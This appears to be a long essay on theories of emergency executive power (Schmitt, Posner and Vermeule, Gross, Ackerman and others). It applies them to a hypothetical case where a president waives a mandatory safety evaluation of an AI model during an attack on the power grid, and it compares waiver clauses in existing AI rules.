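The president can tell that the grid is down, but the developer's staff may be the only people who know whether the model can repair it or might damage a utility's control systems. Much of the decision about what to do would then depend on the company, even though the president decides that an emergency exists.

Bodin thought sovereignty could not be shared, and Schmitt praised him for it. Bodin argued that a prince who had to consult a senate before acting in an emergency would have to let his subjects dispense with him. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, where company managers and officials vote together, is the kind of arrangement he thought absurd. On Schmitt's theory, the committee should break down at the first serious disagreement, with one side taking control. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected legal trouble from unwilling executives, which seems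 a better guess than a breakdown.

Trump has expressed a view similar to Schmitt's. On September 14, 2026, he wrote that AI needed no control other than a strong and smart president (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He also said that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies (Scripps News, *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*). Schmitt's sovereign would not need to appeal to existing law in this way. Trump was arguing against new regulation, and his post does not prove what he or the courts would do in an emergency.

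### Can law govern the decision?

Hans Kelsen, an Austrian jurist and Schmitt's main opponent, wanted a legal theory with no sovereign above the rules. In that spirit, one could reply to Schmitt that the decision-maker can be specified by law. A statute on AI testing could let one named official shorten an evaluation, on stated grounds and subject to court review. The official might choose badly, but the authority to choose would still come from the law. Kelsen wanted a constitutional court to guard the constitution, whereas Schmitt gave that role to the president.

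Schmitt answers that rules about who decides also presuppose normal conditions. In real chaos, he thought, following the usual procedures would produce haphazard results and get in the way of ending the emergency. This answer is weak in the 72-hour case because, although a blackout in several states is a disaster, the courts are open and Congress can meet.

Ferejohn and Hills object that Schmitt never showed that an unchecked president would handle crises well. He could cite the end of hyperinflation, but he had no general reason to expect the same success in other crises. The objection matters a great deal to whether a fast waiver of AI safety checks is wise, since an untested model might make a blackout worse, but it matters less to whether one would happen.

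Dyzenhaus, in *The Constitution of Law*, argues that law contains moral resources that judges can use even in an emergency. He distinguishes the rule of law from rule by law, in which the executive can cite a statute but ignores the principles behind it. He admits that the judicial record is "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous".

Dyzenhaus's examples include *Liversidge v. Anderson*, a British case from 1942. A wartime regulation let a minister detain anyone whom he had "reasonable cause to believe" to be of hostile origins or associations. The majority held that the minister's own word was enough, and only Lord Atkin dissented. South Africa's highest court later relied on the same reasoning when it refused to order reading and writing materials for a detained opponent of apartheid. Courts could defer to officials in the same way under an AI statute that allowed a waiver whenever an official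 had "reasonable cause" to think a model was needed. Dyzenhaus shows that judges could have resisted, but his cases suggest that judges under pressure will probably defer, which supports Schmitt's view.

In a 2004 typology that Loevy cites, John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino separate emergency powers written into a constitution, like those in Article 48, from powers that a legislature grants by statute. They note that established democracies now mostly use statutes. American presidents, for example, nearly always name a statute when they act in an emergency. This habit would be hard to explain if, as Schmitt held, the sovereign could simply suspend the law.

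A Schmittian can reply that the statutes are so broad that the president still decides. Strong, in a foreword to *Political Theology*, repeats the political theorist William Scheuerman's warning that US law already contains enough open-ended emergency powers to give the executive a free hand. Dyzenhaus's distinction partly supports this, since a statute that permits any action does not constrain anyone. Oren Gross, an American legal scholar, also accepts that law cannot accommodate a true emergency, though he wants officials to admit openly that they have broken it.

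The reply works better for sanctions than for a safety test. Congress has granted sweeping powers over sanctions, but to waive a safety test a president would have to stretch a law written for something else, and others could contest his reading. The reply also risks making the theory hard to refute. If a president who breaks the law confirms the theory, and one who wins in court has only found a grey hole, then only a president's defeat could count against the theory.

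Schmitt conceded, as his followers usually do not, that if a constitution could confine emergency measures by mutual control, a time limit or a list of powers, the question of sovereignty would become less significant, though it would not disappear. Congress could write all three limits into an AI testing law by letting the president waive an evaluation for one named model, for 14 days, with a report to Congress. The president would then have a legal way to get the model by day 7, and much less reason to claim that the law no longer applied.

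## Posner and Vermeule's claim that politics, not law, limits the executive

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, agree with Schmitt that law does little to restrain a president in a crisis. But in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) they argue that elections, public opinion and the scrutiny of educated elites still do, and that these political limits have largely replaced legal ones. If this executive unbound thesis is right, voters would do more than judges to restrain a president who wanted an untested AI model released.

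### Why law gives way

Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, sets out the argument before disputing it. The argument begins with Congress, whose members have little incentive to prepare for a crisis and too little information to manage one, so they give the executive broad new powers when a crisis comes. Posner and Vermeule's main examples, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, are the September 11 attacks and the financial crash of 2008. Congress delegated large powers both times, as frightened voters wanted fast action and legislators knew how little they understood.

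Courts act even later because they have to wait for someone to sue. Judges who know that the executive is better informed are also reluctant to overrule it and risk losing public support. Posner and Vermeule calculate that court orders account for less than 4% of the releases from the Guantánamo Bay prison.

Congress has also tried to restrain presidents in advance, with general statutes such as the War Powers Resolution of 1973 and the National Emergencies Act. Posner and Vermeule think these have failed. Mortenson (2014), in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, rejects most of their thesis but accepts much of their argument about these statutes. A scandal produces a strict law, the public loses interest, and the next president finds the law much easier to ignore. A law on AI testing passed after an accident could easily lose its force in the same way.

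The book also takes up Vermeule's earlier argument that the Administrative Procedure Act is too flexible to restrain the executive. *A review of The Executive Unbound*, in the Claremont Review of Books, counters that if judges can tighten or loosen their scrutiny as they please, the Act's vague standards give power to the courts rather than the president.

Posner and Vermeule also think judges are right to defer. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argued that courts in an emergency should uphold government measures that have any rational basis, which would mean upholding almost all of them. They reasoned that more security usually means less liberty, and that the executive, though it makes mistakes, is better placed than a judge to decide how much liberty to give up for security.

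The argument that judges should defer to the president because he knows more is weaker than usual in the 72-hour case. He knows far more than a judge about the state of the grid, but no more about whether the model is safe. The evaluation is meant to find that out, so a president who ends it on day 7 is asking judges to defer to knowledge he has chosen not to acquire.

### How a president earns trust by binding himself

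If politics is what limits a president, his power depends on whether the public trusts him. Voters cannot see the intelligence he sees. Posner and Vermeule (2007) point out in *The Credible Executive* that a president with bad motives can also give the same speeches as one with good motives. Voters may therefore refuse an honest president powers that they would want him to have if they knew his motives were good.

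Their solution is executive self-binding, in which the president accepts a limit that would cost a dishonest president too much. Posner and Vermeule suggest several ways to do this:

- He can set up independent commissions or appoint members of the other party.
- He can choose policies that his own party dislikes.
- He can act abroad only together with other countries.
- He can open his decisions to outside view.
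- He can accept strict liability, so that the government pays for the harm it causes even if it was not at fault.

All of these reduce the president's control, which is why they are believable.

In the 72-hour case, the president could put a well-known critic from the other party in charge of the release. He could also let the evaluators keep testing while the utilities used the model, publish the test results, and promise to pay for any damage. These terms would be easy to accept for a president who only wanted the power back on, but much harder for one who was using the blackout as a pretext to end mandatory testing. A waiver on these terms might be safer than one that only met the letter of a statute. But the steps are voluntary, and a president who is already popular has little reason to take them.

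Ferejohn (2012) questions whether voters can limit the executive at all, given that a president serves four years and impeachment is a weak threat. A president in his second term does not face voters again. Posner and Vermeule answer that such a president still cares about his place in history and whether his policies survive, but this seems a weak safeguard against a decision made in three days.

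### Posner's corrections and the four theories

Many readers took the book to mean that a president has unlimited power. Posner called this a caricature in *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, an undated blog post that seems to come from early in Trump's first term. He said the book argues only that the executive now makes most policy, although in the official story Congress still does. Congress gave up most of this power voluntarily and could, at least formally, take it back. He added that a chapter on how emergencies widen a president's freedom would make little sense if that freedom were already complete. He had just argued in a newspaper article that a court might block Trump's border wall if it failed a cost-benefit test.

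He returned to the subject ten days after Trump declared a national emergency over the coronavirus. In *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition*, Posner (2020) conceded that the book's introduction and conclusion had overstated its case, and he compared four theories of crisis government:

- **The liberal view.** The legislature plans for crises, authorizes any new powers at the start and can revoke them at any time. Posner dismissed this as a "treasured myth".
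- **The constitution with exceptions.** Power shifts to the executive, but the legislature has to recognize the crisis or ratify what the executive does. It can also declare the crisis over, and fundamental rights remain in force. Posner thought this partly described the United States.
- **The emergency constitution.** The legislature authorizes emergency powers in advance, and the executive decides when to use them and may resist attempts to end the emergency. Each crisis leaves the executive somewhat stronger in normal times. Posner thought the country was moving this way.
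- **We're always in crisis.** One emergency follows another without a break, and politics may be the only limit left. Posner thought the country had not reached this point.

Posner's evidence was that Congress had already given the president almost unlimited powers over contagious disease, and that the courts had so far done little except close their doors. He made this forecast in the first weeks of the pandemic, and later research across many countries found courts and legislatures more active than he expected. His view that each crisis strengthens the executive is also hard to reconcile with his and Vermeule's earlier attack on the idea of a ratchet.

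A testing law could fit either of the middle two theories, depending on its waiver clause. It would fit the constitution with exceptions if a waiver lapsed unless Congress ratified it within two weeks, and the emergency constitution if the president alone decided when to waive testing and for how long.

### What the thesis predicts for the 72-hour case

If Posner and Vermeule's thesis is right, the president would waive the safety tests quickly, probably within a day or two, under an existing statute. He would use the testing law's emergency clause if it has one. Otherwise, his lawyers would probably stretch the Defense Production Act to cover ending a test. On this view, no judge would reject that reading in time, and Congress would be more likely to ratify the waiver than to reverse it.

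Schmitt's theory predicts equally fast action, but the president in Posner and Vermeule's account cites a statute, because legal cover is easy to find and admitting he broke the law would give his opponents an argument against him.

The two theories differ more about what could stop him. Schmitt's sovereign needs society's general backing but not its approval for each measure, whereas Posner and Vermeule's president has to worry about approval for each one. Their thesis predicts that he would hesitate to release the model if most people feared it more than the blackout, even if the law were the same. If he released it and it damaged a power station, they would expect public anger to end the waiver sooner than any lawsuit.

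Political backlash has the same timing problem as a court ruling. No election falls between day 4 and day 7, so politics can restrain the president in those three days only if he anticipates the blame. Posner and Vermeule rely on this anticipation. But a president, or the official who has to sign the waiver, can also anticipate a lawsuit or an investigation, and it is hard to see why only the fear of voters would restrain them.

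The clearest evidence against the thesis would be a president who had public support for a waiver but held back because his lawyers told him it was illegal.

### Evidence that presidents still obey the law

Huq's best example comes from the financial crisis. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion in return for a stake of nearly 80%. On September 25, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told congressional leaders that the Fed had reached the limits of its legal authority and that they needed legislation to prevent a depression. The meeting broke up in disorder, and Paulson knelt before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi to beg for the legislation.

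The matter was urgent and highly technical, and few members of Congress understood it. According to the thesis, the executive should dominate in these conditions, yet Paulson asked for permission. Posner and Vermeule reply that Congress pushed back only somewhat and then passed much of what the executive wanted. But Congress did so on October 3, eight days after the meeting, which would be too late for the grid.

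The example does not fully apply to a safety test. Paulson needed money, and the Constitution forbids spending that Congress has not approved. Federal law also makes it an offense for officials to commit funds they do not have. A president can waive an evaluation without money from Congress, so he can act before he has to defend the decision.

Huq's other example comes closer to being evidence against the thesis. In July 2011, Congress was refusing to raise the legal limit on federal borrowing. Posner and Vermeule urged President Obama to raise it himself, partly because they thought he would have broad political support. Obama said he sympathized with the wish to act alone, but "that's not how our democracy works", and he kept negotiating. He may also have feared that investors would refuse bonds of doubtful legality, but in that case the law would still have restrained him, through other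 people's respect for it.

Huq thinks law and politics work together. A statute gives a president's opponents something definite to accuse him of breaking, and they make the accusation hurt him politically. According to Mortenson, even Posner and Vermeule concede in passing that breaking a very specific statute may harm a president politically. A requirement for a 30-day evaluation is very specific. If Congress had required only "adequate testing", a president could call three days adequate, and few voters would know whether to object.

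Huq also objects that Posner and Vermeule assume officials care about policy results but never about legality for its own sake, which guarantees that law will look weak. He adds that they offer no evidence that judges consider themselves incompetent in a crisis, and that a judge can issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, quickly enough to matter.

Mortenson takes his evidence largely from Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush. The office advises the executive on what it may lawfully do. Goldsmith wanted to find a legal basis for an important counterterrorism program and was under heavy pressure to do so, but for months he could not.

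The best example is the CIA's program of harsh interrogation. In 2005, after photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq had leaked, a Congress controlled by President Bush's party passed the Detainee Treatment Act to restrict the program. Bush signed the act with a statement reserving his powers as commander in chief. The CIA still refused to continue without new legal assurances, because the Justice Department's memos from earlier that year predated the act. Bush wanted the program to continue, but his own officials feared investigation and prosecution.

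Mortenson also disputes the Guantánamo figure, because a count of releases by court order leaves out prisoners the government freed to avoid a hearing. The government released Yaser Hamdi, for example, soon after the Supreme Court ruled that it had to justify holding him.

This is the most serious reply for a release gate, because someone below the president has to carry out the waiver. An official might have to certify that the evaluation was complete, and the developer's lawyers would want written protection before the model was released. Any of them could cause a day's delay by asking for a legal opinion. But the interrogation act came more than four years after the September 11 attacks, and frightened officials may be much more compliant in the first three days. A former lawyer at the same Justice Department office says in Executive Functions' *The Most Dangerous Branch* that very little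 of what he worked on reached a court, and that the executive typically wins when a matter stays out of court.

Posner and Vermeule could answer that officials' respect for law is just one more political preference. Mortenson responds that this would save their thesis by making it untestable. If a president who obeys a law he dislikes is merely responding to politics, no behavior could show that law restrains him.

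Prakash (2013), in *The Imbecilic Executive*, argues from history that the presidency has no emergency powers of its own. "Imbecilic" has its old meaning of "weak". During the Revolutionary War, George Washington took property and tried civilians before military courts only when Congress had passed temporary laws allowing it, and his authority ended when they expired. The Constitution then gave the president Washington's title, commander in chief, with no sign that it now carried wider powers.

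An English case that Prakash mentions is closer to a waiver. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the Crown from suspending laws or excusing individuals from them. The Crown later suspended an export law during a famine, and in 1767 Parliament rebuked it and reaffirmed the rule. A president who cancelled a safety test without authority from Congress would be claiming a power that Parliament had denied the Crown.

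Prakash describes modern presidents as quick to claim sweeping powers but unwilling to admit breaking the law, so they stretch statutes, sometimes beyond recognition. This is close to how Posner and Vermeule expect a president to behave. Prakash's history shows that Americans built up the strong emergency presidency over time, but it gives little reason to expect that a president today would be slower to waive AI safety checks.

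### How AI could weaken both kinds of limit

This debate assumes a president with human staff and limited attention. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture republished by the Institute for Law & AI, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI will remove many of the practical limits on the presidency. The title refers to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everything the executive branch does.

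Rozenshtein describes five ways this could happen. AI gives foreign attackers new weapons, so presidents will have more emergencies to declare. It lets the government detect and punish every violation of a law, where officials once had to choose which ones to pursue. It lets the White House flood public debate with messages tailored to each voter. It makes secret military decisions harder for Congress to understand and too fast for it to follow. A model trained on the president's statements could also check the work of millions of officials against his preferences.

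Rozenshtein's example of an AI emergency is very close to the 72-hour case. A foreign adversary uses AI to attack the power grid or other infrastructure, and within hours the president invokes IEEPA, the Defense Production Act and his constitutional powers. The crisis might pass in 48 hours, but the surveillance systems the president set up stay in place. Rozenshtein expects judges to defer almost automatically. He was speaking four months before the Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs Trump had imposed under IEEPA.

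If Rozenshtein is right, voters may not be able to judge the president for themselves, as Posner and Vermeule's argument requires. A White House that can shape what each voter reads about a failed AI release may never face the backlash that is supposed to restrain it. But Rozenshtein's argument is weaker here than he suggests, because the president's opponents can use the same tools.

The fifth change would weaken Mortenson's side more. The CIA stopped because people inside it were worried about the law, and a president who could monitor every memo would spot such people early and replace them. Rozenshtein offers modest evidence that this has begun. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, used a Meta model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. That falls far short of controlling an agency, but a federal testing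 center is small, and a president would not need much software to find out which of its evaluators were likely to refuse to sign.

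## Business as usual, accommodation and extra-legal measures

Schmitt, Posner and Vermeule mostly describe what executives do with the law in a crisis. Oren Gross mostly asks what the law should tell them to do. Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, sorts the answers into three models:

- **Business as usual.** The same legal rules apply in a crisis as in normal times.
- **Accommodation.** The law bends in a crisis, through emergency clauses, special statutes or looser interpretation.
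- **Extra-legal measures.** Officials may break the law openly in a grave crisis, and then submit to public judgment.

He wrote about violent crises, such as wars, rebellions and terrorist attacks, and set aside economic crises and natural disasters. His subject clearly covers the attack on the grid in the 72-hour case, but not a fear that a rival country is about to pull ahead in AI.

Gross expects frightened governments to overreact. People judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, and they give too little weight to harms that come later. In the 72-hour case, this favors a waiver because a blackout is much easier to picture than what an untested AI model might do inside a utility's control system.

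### Business as usual and *Ex parte Milligan*

In *Law for all seasons*, a chapter of their book *Law in Times of Crisis*, Gross and Ní Aoláin (2006) explain that business as usual rejects emergency changes to the constitution, to statutes and, in at least one version, to how judges read them. Its supporters still want the government to fight the crisis, but they think ordinary law already gives the government all the power it needs.

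The classic statement of the business-as-usual view comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866). During the Civil War, a military commission convicted Lambdin Milligan, a civilian in Indiana, which had never joined the Confederacy. The justices agreed that he should be released because Congress had not authorized such trials, but they split over whether it could have. Justice David Davis, writing for the majority, said that the Constitution applies "equally in war and in peace". He thought the government could suspend only habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a judge review his detention, because the Constitution itself provides for that suspension. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, writing for four justices, thought Congress could send civilians before military courts in a time of great public danger.

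Critics of *Milligan* point out that the Court published its opinions in December 1866, when the war was over and Lincoln was dead. While the fighting continued, it had declined to intervene in the similar case of Clement Vallandigham. The Court more or less admitted the reason, writing in *Milligan* that "the temper of the times" had not allowed calm discussion during the rebellion. Davis also accepted that martial law could be lawful in some circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with a constitution that is the same in war and peace.

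For a release gate, business as usual would mean a statute that requires 30 days of evaluation and has no waiver clause. A president who wanted the AI model by day 7 would have to persuade Congress to amend the law. This is clear enough as a recommendation, but it is not very believable as a prediction that the utilities would wait until Congress acted or the evaluation ended. The more careful defenders of business as usual do not make that prediction.

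They argue that a strict rule is worth having even if officials will break it in the worst crises, a point Gross takes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. An official who knows that the law has no emergency exception has to fear exposure, a lawsuit or (much less likely) prosecution. He may therefore obey in lesser crises, where an exception would have tempted him. Clear rules also help judges make unpopular decisions. In the AI case, a rule without exceptions might help in the next ten minor scares rather than in the attack on the grid.

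The main objection to business as usual is hypocrisy. In the 1980s, Israel's security service used force in interrogations, which the law did not allow. A commission of inquiry concluded in 1987 that when those responsible for a legal system know of such conduct and ignore it, the rule of law is only a pretence. A testing statute without a waiver clause could lead to the same hypocrisy. Officials who felt they had to release the AI model might falsely certify on day 7 that the evaluation was complete, and a court might condemn them a year later. The most realistic prediction under business as usual is therefore a disguised waiver, with legal consequences that come too late to affect this crisis.

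### Three ways for the law to bend

In *Models of accommodation* (2006), Gross and Ní Aoláin treat the Roman dictatorship as the prototype of accommodation, because the Romans made an emergency office a regular part of their constitution. Modern forms of accommodation differ in where the flexibility comes from.

**Constitutional accommodation** puts emergency powers in the constitution, as Weimar Germany did in Article 48. The US Constitution contains few such powers beyond the clause on suspending habeas corpus, which can't reasonably be read to cover AI safety tests.

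**Legislative accommodation** comes in two types. Legislators may amend an ordinary law under the pressure of a crisis, for instance by cutting every AI evaluation from 30 days to 10. The change becomes part of ordinary law and also applies to models unrelated to the crisis. They may instead write rules that apply only in an emergency, such as a waiver clause. A Senate committee found in the 1970s that the United States had at least 470 significant emergency statutes without time limits.

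**Interpretive accommodation** changes the meaning of a law without changing its words. In 1916, Congress imposed an eight-hour day on the railroads to prevent a national strike. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in *Wilson v. New* in March 1917, shortly before the country entered the First World War. Chief Justice Edward White wrote that an emergency cannot create a power but can be a reason to use one that already exists. The Court used the same reasoning in 1934 to uphold a Minnesota law that gave relief to people who could not pay their mortgages. An official who decided that three intensive days of testing counted as "an evaluation" would be doing something similar.

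Presidents have also claimed that emergency powers are inherent in their office. Gross counts this as accommodation too, because a president who makes the claim insists that he is obeying the Constitution. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim in 1952, after President Truman seized the steel mills.

The best argument for accommodation is that it lets a government act early. A government without emergency powers may hesitate to break the law until the danger has grown and only drastic measures will work. A president who could lawfully release an AI model to a few defenders on day 5 might not need to release it to every utility in the country on day 10. Gross argues, however, that flexible rules are easy to manipulate, that courts and legislatures guard them badly under pressure, and that the exceptions tend to outlast the crisis.

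Accommodation predicts much the same fast waiver in the 72-hour case as Posner and Vermeule do, but with a legal clause to justify it. Opponents can then dispute whether the right person signed, whether the emergency met the clause's terms and when the waiver ends. How much friction this produces depends mostly on the clause's wording.

### Waiver clauses in existing AI rules

Three existing rules show how officials and legislators have drafted such clauses for AI.

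The EU AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. For most uses, the developer does this check itself. Article 46 lets a national regulator allow a system onto the market before the assessment is finished. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest.

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version requires senior officials to review certain weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them. M-25-21 is a 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It requires agencies that use AI in "high-impact" ways to follow minimum practices, including testing before deployment.

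| Rule | Who may waive | Ground | How long | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | A national market surveillance authority. In urgent cases, police or civil protection authorities may use the system first and ask afterwards | Exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets | A limited period, while the assessment continues | To the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object |
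| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | No limit stated | None to Congress under the directive itself |
| OMB M-25-21 (2025) | The agency's chief AI officer | Compliance would raise overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations | No fixed end; the officer may revoke the waiver at any time | To OMB, with a public summary |

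Each clause also keeps some check in place. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review but not the legal review. An agency's chief AI officer must write a risk assessment for the particular system. Under Article 46, the regulator can postpone the assessment procedure but must still conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness.

That last condition would be a problem in the 72-hour case. A European electricity company is neither a police force nor a civil protection authority, so it would need the regulator's permission in advance. The regulator would have to vouch for an AI model that nobody had finished testing. It might refuse, or it might sign anyway out of fear. If it signed, the Commission or another member state could object within 15 days, and the Commission could then find the authorization unjustified and have it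 withdrawn, but probably only after the utilities had begun to use the system. The Act might not cover a tool used purely for cybersecurity, since its preamble excludes such tools from the safety components that count as high-risk.

The American clauses would be of little use to the president. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons and exempts cyber capabilities. M-25-21 binds federal agencies, so it would apply to the AI model's use by a federal power supplier such as the Bonneville Power Administration, but not by a private utility. Both are executive policies, so the executive can rewrite them without Congress. Congress has separately required the Pentagon to report on the autonomous weapons it approves, but none of these rules makes a waiver expire unless Congress renews it.

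### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, an American constitutional scholar, proposed a rule of that kind in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004). He wanted to break a cycle in which each terrorist attack brings more repressive laws that fail to prevent the next one. Gross opens his article with Ackerman's warning about this cycle.

After a major attack, the president could use emergency powers on his own for about a week, just long enough for Congress to meet. The powers would then lapse unless a majority voted for them. That vote would last two months, and each later renewal would need more support: 60% for the next two months, 70% for the two after that, and 80% from then on. Members of opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and the executive would have to show them its documents. Ackerman was thinking chiefly of the detention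 of terrorist suspects. Applied to a waiver of AI testing, with every member of Congress voting, his scheme would require these votes:

| Time since Congress first approved the waiver | Share needed to continue | Senate (of 100) | House (of 435) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vote | Majority | 51 | 218 |
| Two months | 60% | 60 | 261 |
| Four months | 70% | 70 | 305 |
| Six months, and every two months after | 80% | 80 | 348 |

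After six months, 21 senators could end the waiver by voting against it. Under the National Emergencies Act, by contrast, Congress has to override the president's veto to end an emergency he wants to keep, which takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators if all of them vote. The 60% step would change less in the Senate than it seems to, since most bills there already need 60 votes to end debate.

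The scheme would not stop the release. The attack comes on day 4, so the president could act alone until about day 11, and the utilities would have the AI model by day 7. Even the 60% vote would come more than a month after the original evaluation was due to end on day 30. The rising majorities would matter only if the president had also suspended testing for later AI models. In that case, he would have to convince a growing share of Congress that the attack on the grid still justified the suspension.

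Ackerman's design also assumes that legislators grow calmer as the weeks pass. They probably do in general, but not always within six months. Fourteen months after the September 11 attacks, the Senate voted 90–9 to create the Department of Homeland Security, a majority large enough to meet Ackerman's highest threshold of 80%. A new department is not an emergency power, but the vote suggests that a popular security measure can reach that threshold.

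A government can also avoid the votes by using a different law. South Africa's constitution, one of Ackerman's precedents, requires 60% of the National Assembly to extend a state of emergency a second time. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister kept extending it for about two years. An American president facing a 70% vote might likewise let the emergency waiver lapse and claim that another statute allowed the same thing. Ackerman recommended his scheme as a reform without predicting that any government would submit to it, and Congress has not adopted it.

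### Breaking the law and admitting it

Gross thinks that business as usual is too rigid and that accommodation gradually corrupts the law. Under his own approach, the testing statute would have no emergency exception. If the president believed the country needed the AI model on day 7, he would release it, say publicly that he had broken the law, and explain why. The public would then approve or condemn his action, directly or through Congress.

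Approval, which Gross calls ratification, can take many forms. Congress might pass an act protecting the officials from lawsuits, or voters might re-elect the president after a campaign in which the release was a major issue. Prosecutors might decline to bring charges, a jury might acquit, or a president might issue a pardon. If the public condemns the release, officials might have to resign or pay damages, or they might face impeachment or criminal charges. Officials cannot know in advance how the public will respond, and Gross wants this uncertainty so that they break the law only when they think the need is very great.

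Gross's position differs from the view that law is irrelevant when a state is in danger. In *Models of extra-legality* (2006), Gross and Ní Aoláin illustrate that view with former Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who said the naval quarantine during the Cuban missile crisis was "not a legal issue". Gross thinks the law still applies and an official who breaks it is still guilty of doing so. He lets the official judge whether the act was necessary, but leaves the separate question of whether it was right to others.

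Gross took part of the idea from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Locke said that rulers have a "prerogative", a power to act for the public good without legal authority and sometimes against the law. He thought the people gave general consent to this power in advance, and that their only remedy if a ruler abused it was revolution. Gross wants the people to judge each use of the power after it happens.

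He found an early American example in the case of Captain George Little. During hostilities with France, Congress had authorized the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams ordered captains to seize ships sailing to or from them. Little obeyed and captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish vessel that had left a French port. In 1804, the Supreme Court held that the president's order could not make the seizure legal and that Little had to pay damages. Congress reimbursed him in 1807.

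In Little's case, the person at risk was the one who carried out the order. If an AI safety test were waived, an evaluator who signed a false certificate on day 7 would be in a similar position. Ratification can also take a long time. General Andrew Jackson paid a $1,000 fine for defying a judge in New Orleans in 1815, and Congress took 29 years to pay him back.

Lincoln's conduct in 1861 is the most famous example, though a less clear-cut one. Confederate forces bombarded Fort Sumter on April 12. Three days later, Lincoln called Congress to meet on July 4, which left him more than eleven weeks to act without it. In that time he blockaded Southern ports, spent money that Congress had not appropriated, enlarged the army and navy beyond their legal limits, and let the army suspend habeas corpus along the railway routes to Washington. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies,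 and most people at the time thought the power to suspend habeas corpus belonged to Congress too.

When Congress met, Lincoln told it that he had taken these steps "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to ratify them. In August, it ratified his actions concerning the armed forces and militia, and in 1863 it passed a broader law that protected officials from liability. On this evidence, he followed Gross's model closely. But Lincoln also argued that the Constitution gave him the power, and that necessity could make otherwise unlawful acts lawful. Gross concedes that both readings are possible. He adds that by July Congress had no real choice but to approve, since the war was under way and the measures were already in force.

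For the 72-hour case, Gross's model describes a release before day 7, an open confession and a later vote. But he does not really predict the confession. By his own account, presidents since Lincoln have consistently claimed that the Constitution allowed their emergency measures, and Congress has delegated so much power to them that they hardly need to claim anything else. Even Thomas Jefferson, who believed that the Louisiana Purchase went beyond the Constitution, said so in a private letter. Gross predicts instead that governments will do whatever they think necessary and then describe it as legal. Posner and Vermeule would agree, although this troubles them much less.

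### Objections from Dyzenhaus and McCardle

David Dyzenhaus, who thinks judges can uphold the rule of law even in an emergency, objects that Gross creates a legal black hole. In *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, McCardle (2022) traces this objection to Hans Kelsen's idea that a state consists entirely of law. If Kelsen is right, a president who acts outside the law has no more authority than anyone else. A developer that received an openly unlawful order to release its AI model could reasonably ask why it should obey.

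Gross had already answered much of this in 2003. He expects officials in a country with respected laws to be uneasy about knowingly breaking one, and more careful still because they will have to justify themselves afterwards. A strained legal opinion removes that unease. He also argues that his model protects the law in ordinary times. Judges can read a testing statute strictly without worrying that their ruling will stop the government from acting in a disaster, because a president can always break the law and take the consequences.

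This reply is weakest in relying on officials to confess. An official willing to break the testing law may be just as willing to break the rule that he should admit it, an objection Gross himself mentions. Concealment would be easy in the AI case because the government would have good reasons to keep secret which flaws an AI model had found in the power grid, and that secrecy could also hide how little the model had been tested.

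McCardle objects that Gross tacitly assumes a utilitarian ethics, on which the right act is the one that does the most good for the most people. Such an ethics can justify placing the whole burden of an emergency on a small group. In the grid case, the waiver might help millions of customers while the risk fell on the few towns whose utilities tried the AI model first.

His other objection is about the victims. Someone the government has wronged can go to court and get a final, public judgment that he was right. If Congress later ratifies the act, he loses some of that vindication, even if he keeps the money. Gross can answer part of this, since he says ratification need not prevent victims from being compensated. But McCardle's point is that victims want the wrong acknowledged, and a vote declaring that the president did well does the opposite.

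McCardle proposes letting officials act against a statute only when a court finds that the action fits fundamental constitutional principles. He bases this on a different reading of Locke, in which a ruler who uses prerogative is still bound by natural law. Under his test, the court considers whether the crisis is imminent and obvious to a reasonable citizen, whether it threatens a rights-respecting society or the rights of many people, and whether there is any realistic alternative. It then weighs these findings against the damage to basic rights and procedures.

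The attack on the grid would probably satisfy most of this test, since it is imminent and obvious, and a 30-day software evaluation is hardly a fundamental right. But the measure must also be rationally connected to ending the crisis, and without the evaluation a judge would not know whether the AI model repairs control systems or damages them. McCardle's approach would still produce a more cautious waiver than Gross's if a court could hear the case in three days. McCardle finds Lincoln's reasoning otherwise compatible with his own, but admits that Lincoln acted without any regard for the courts.

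### Judging a release that nobody can undo

By the time Congress votes on the release, dozens of utilities may hold copies of the AI model, and the release may be impossible to undo. That does not by itself defeat Gross's extra-legal measures model, which relies on officials' fear of later judgment to restrain them before they act. His main example, a police force that tortures a suspect to find a bomb, also involves an act that nobody can undo.

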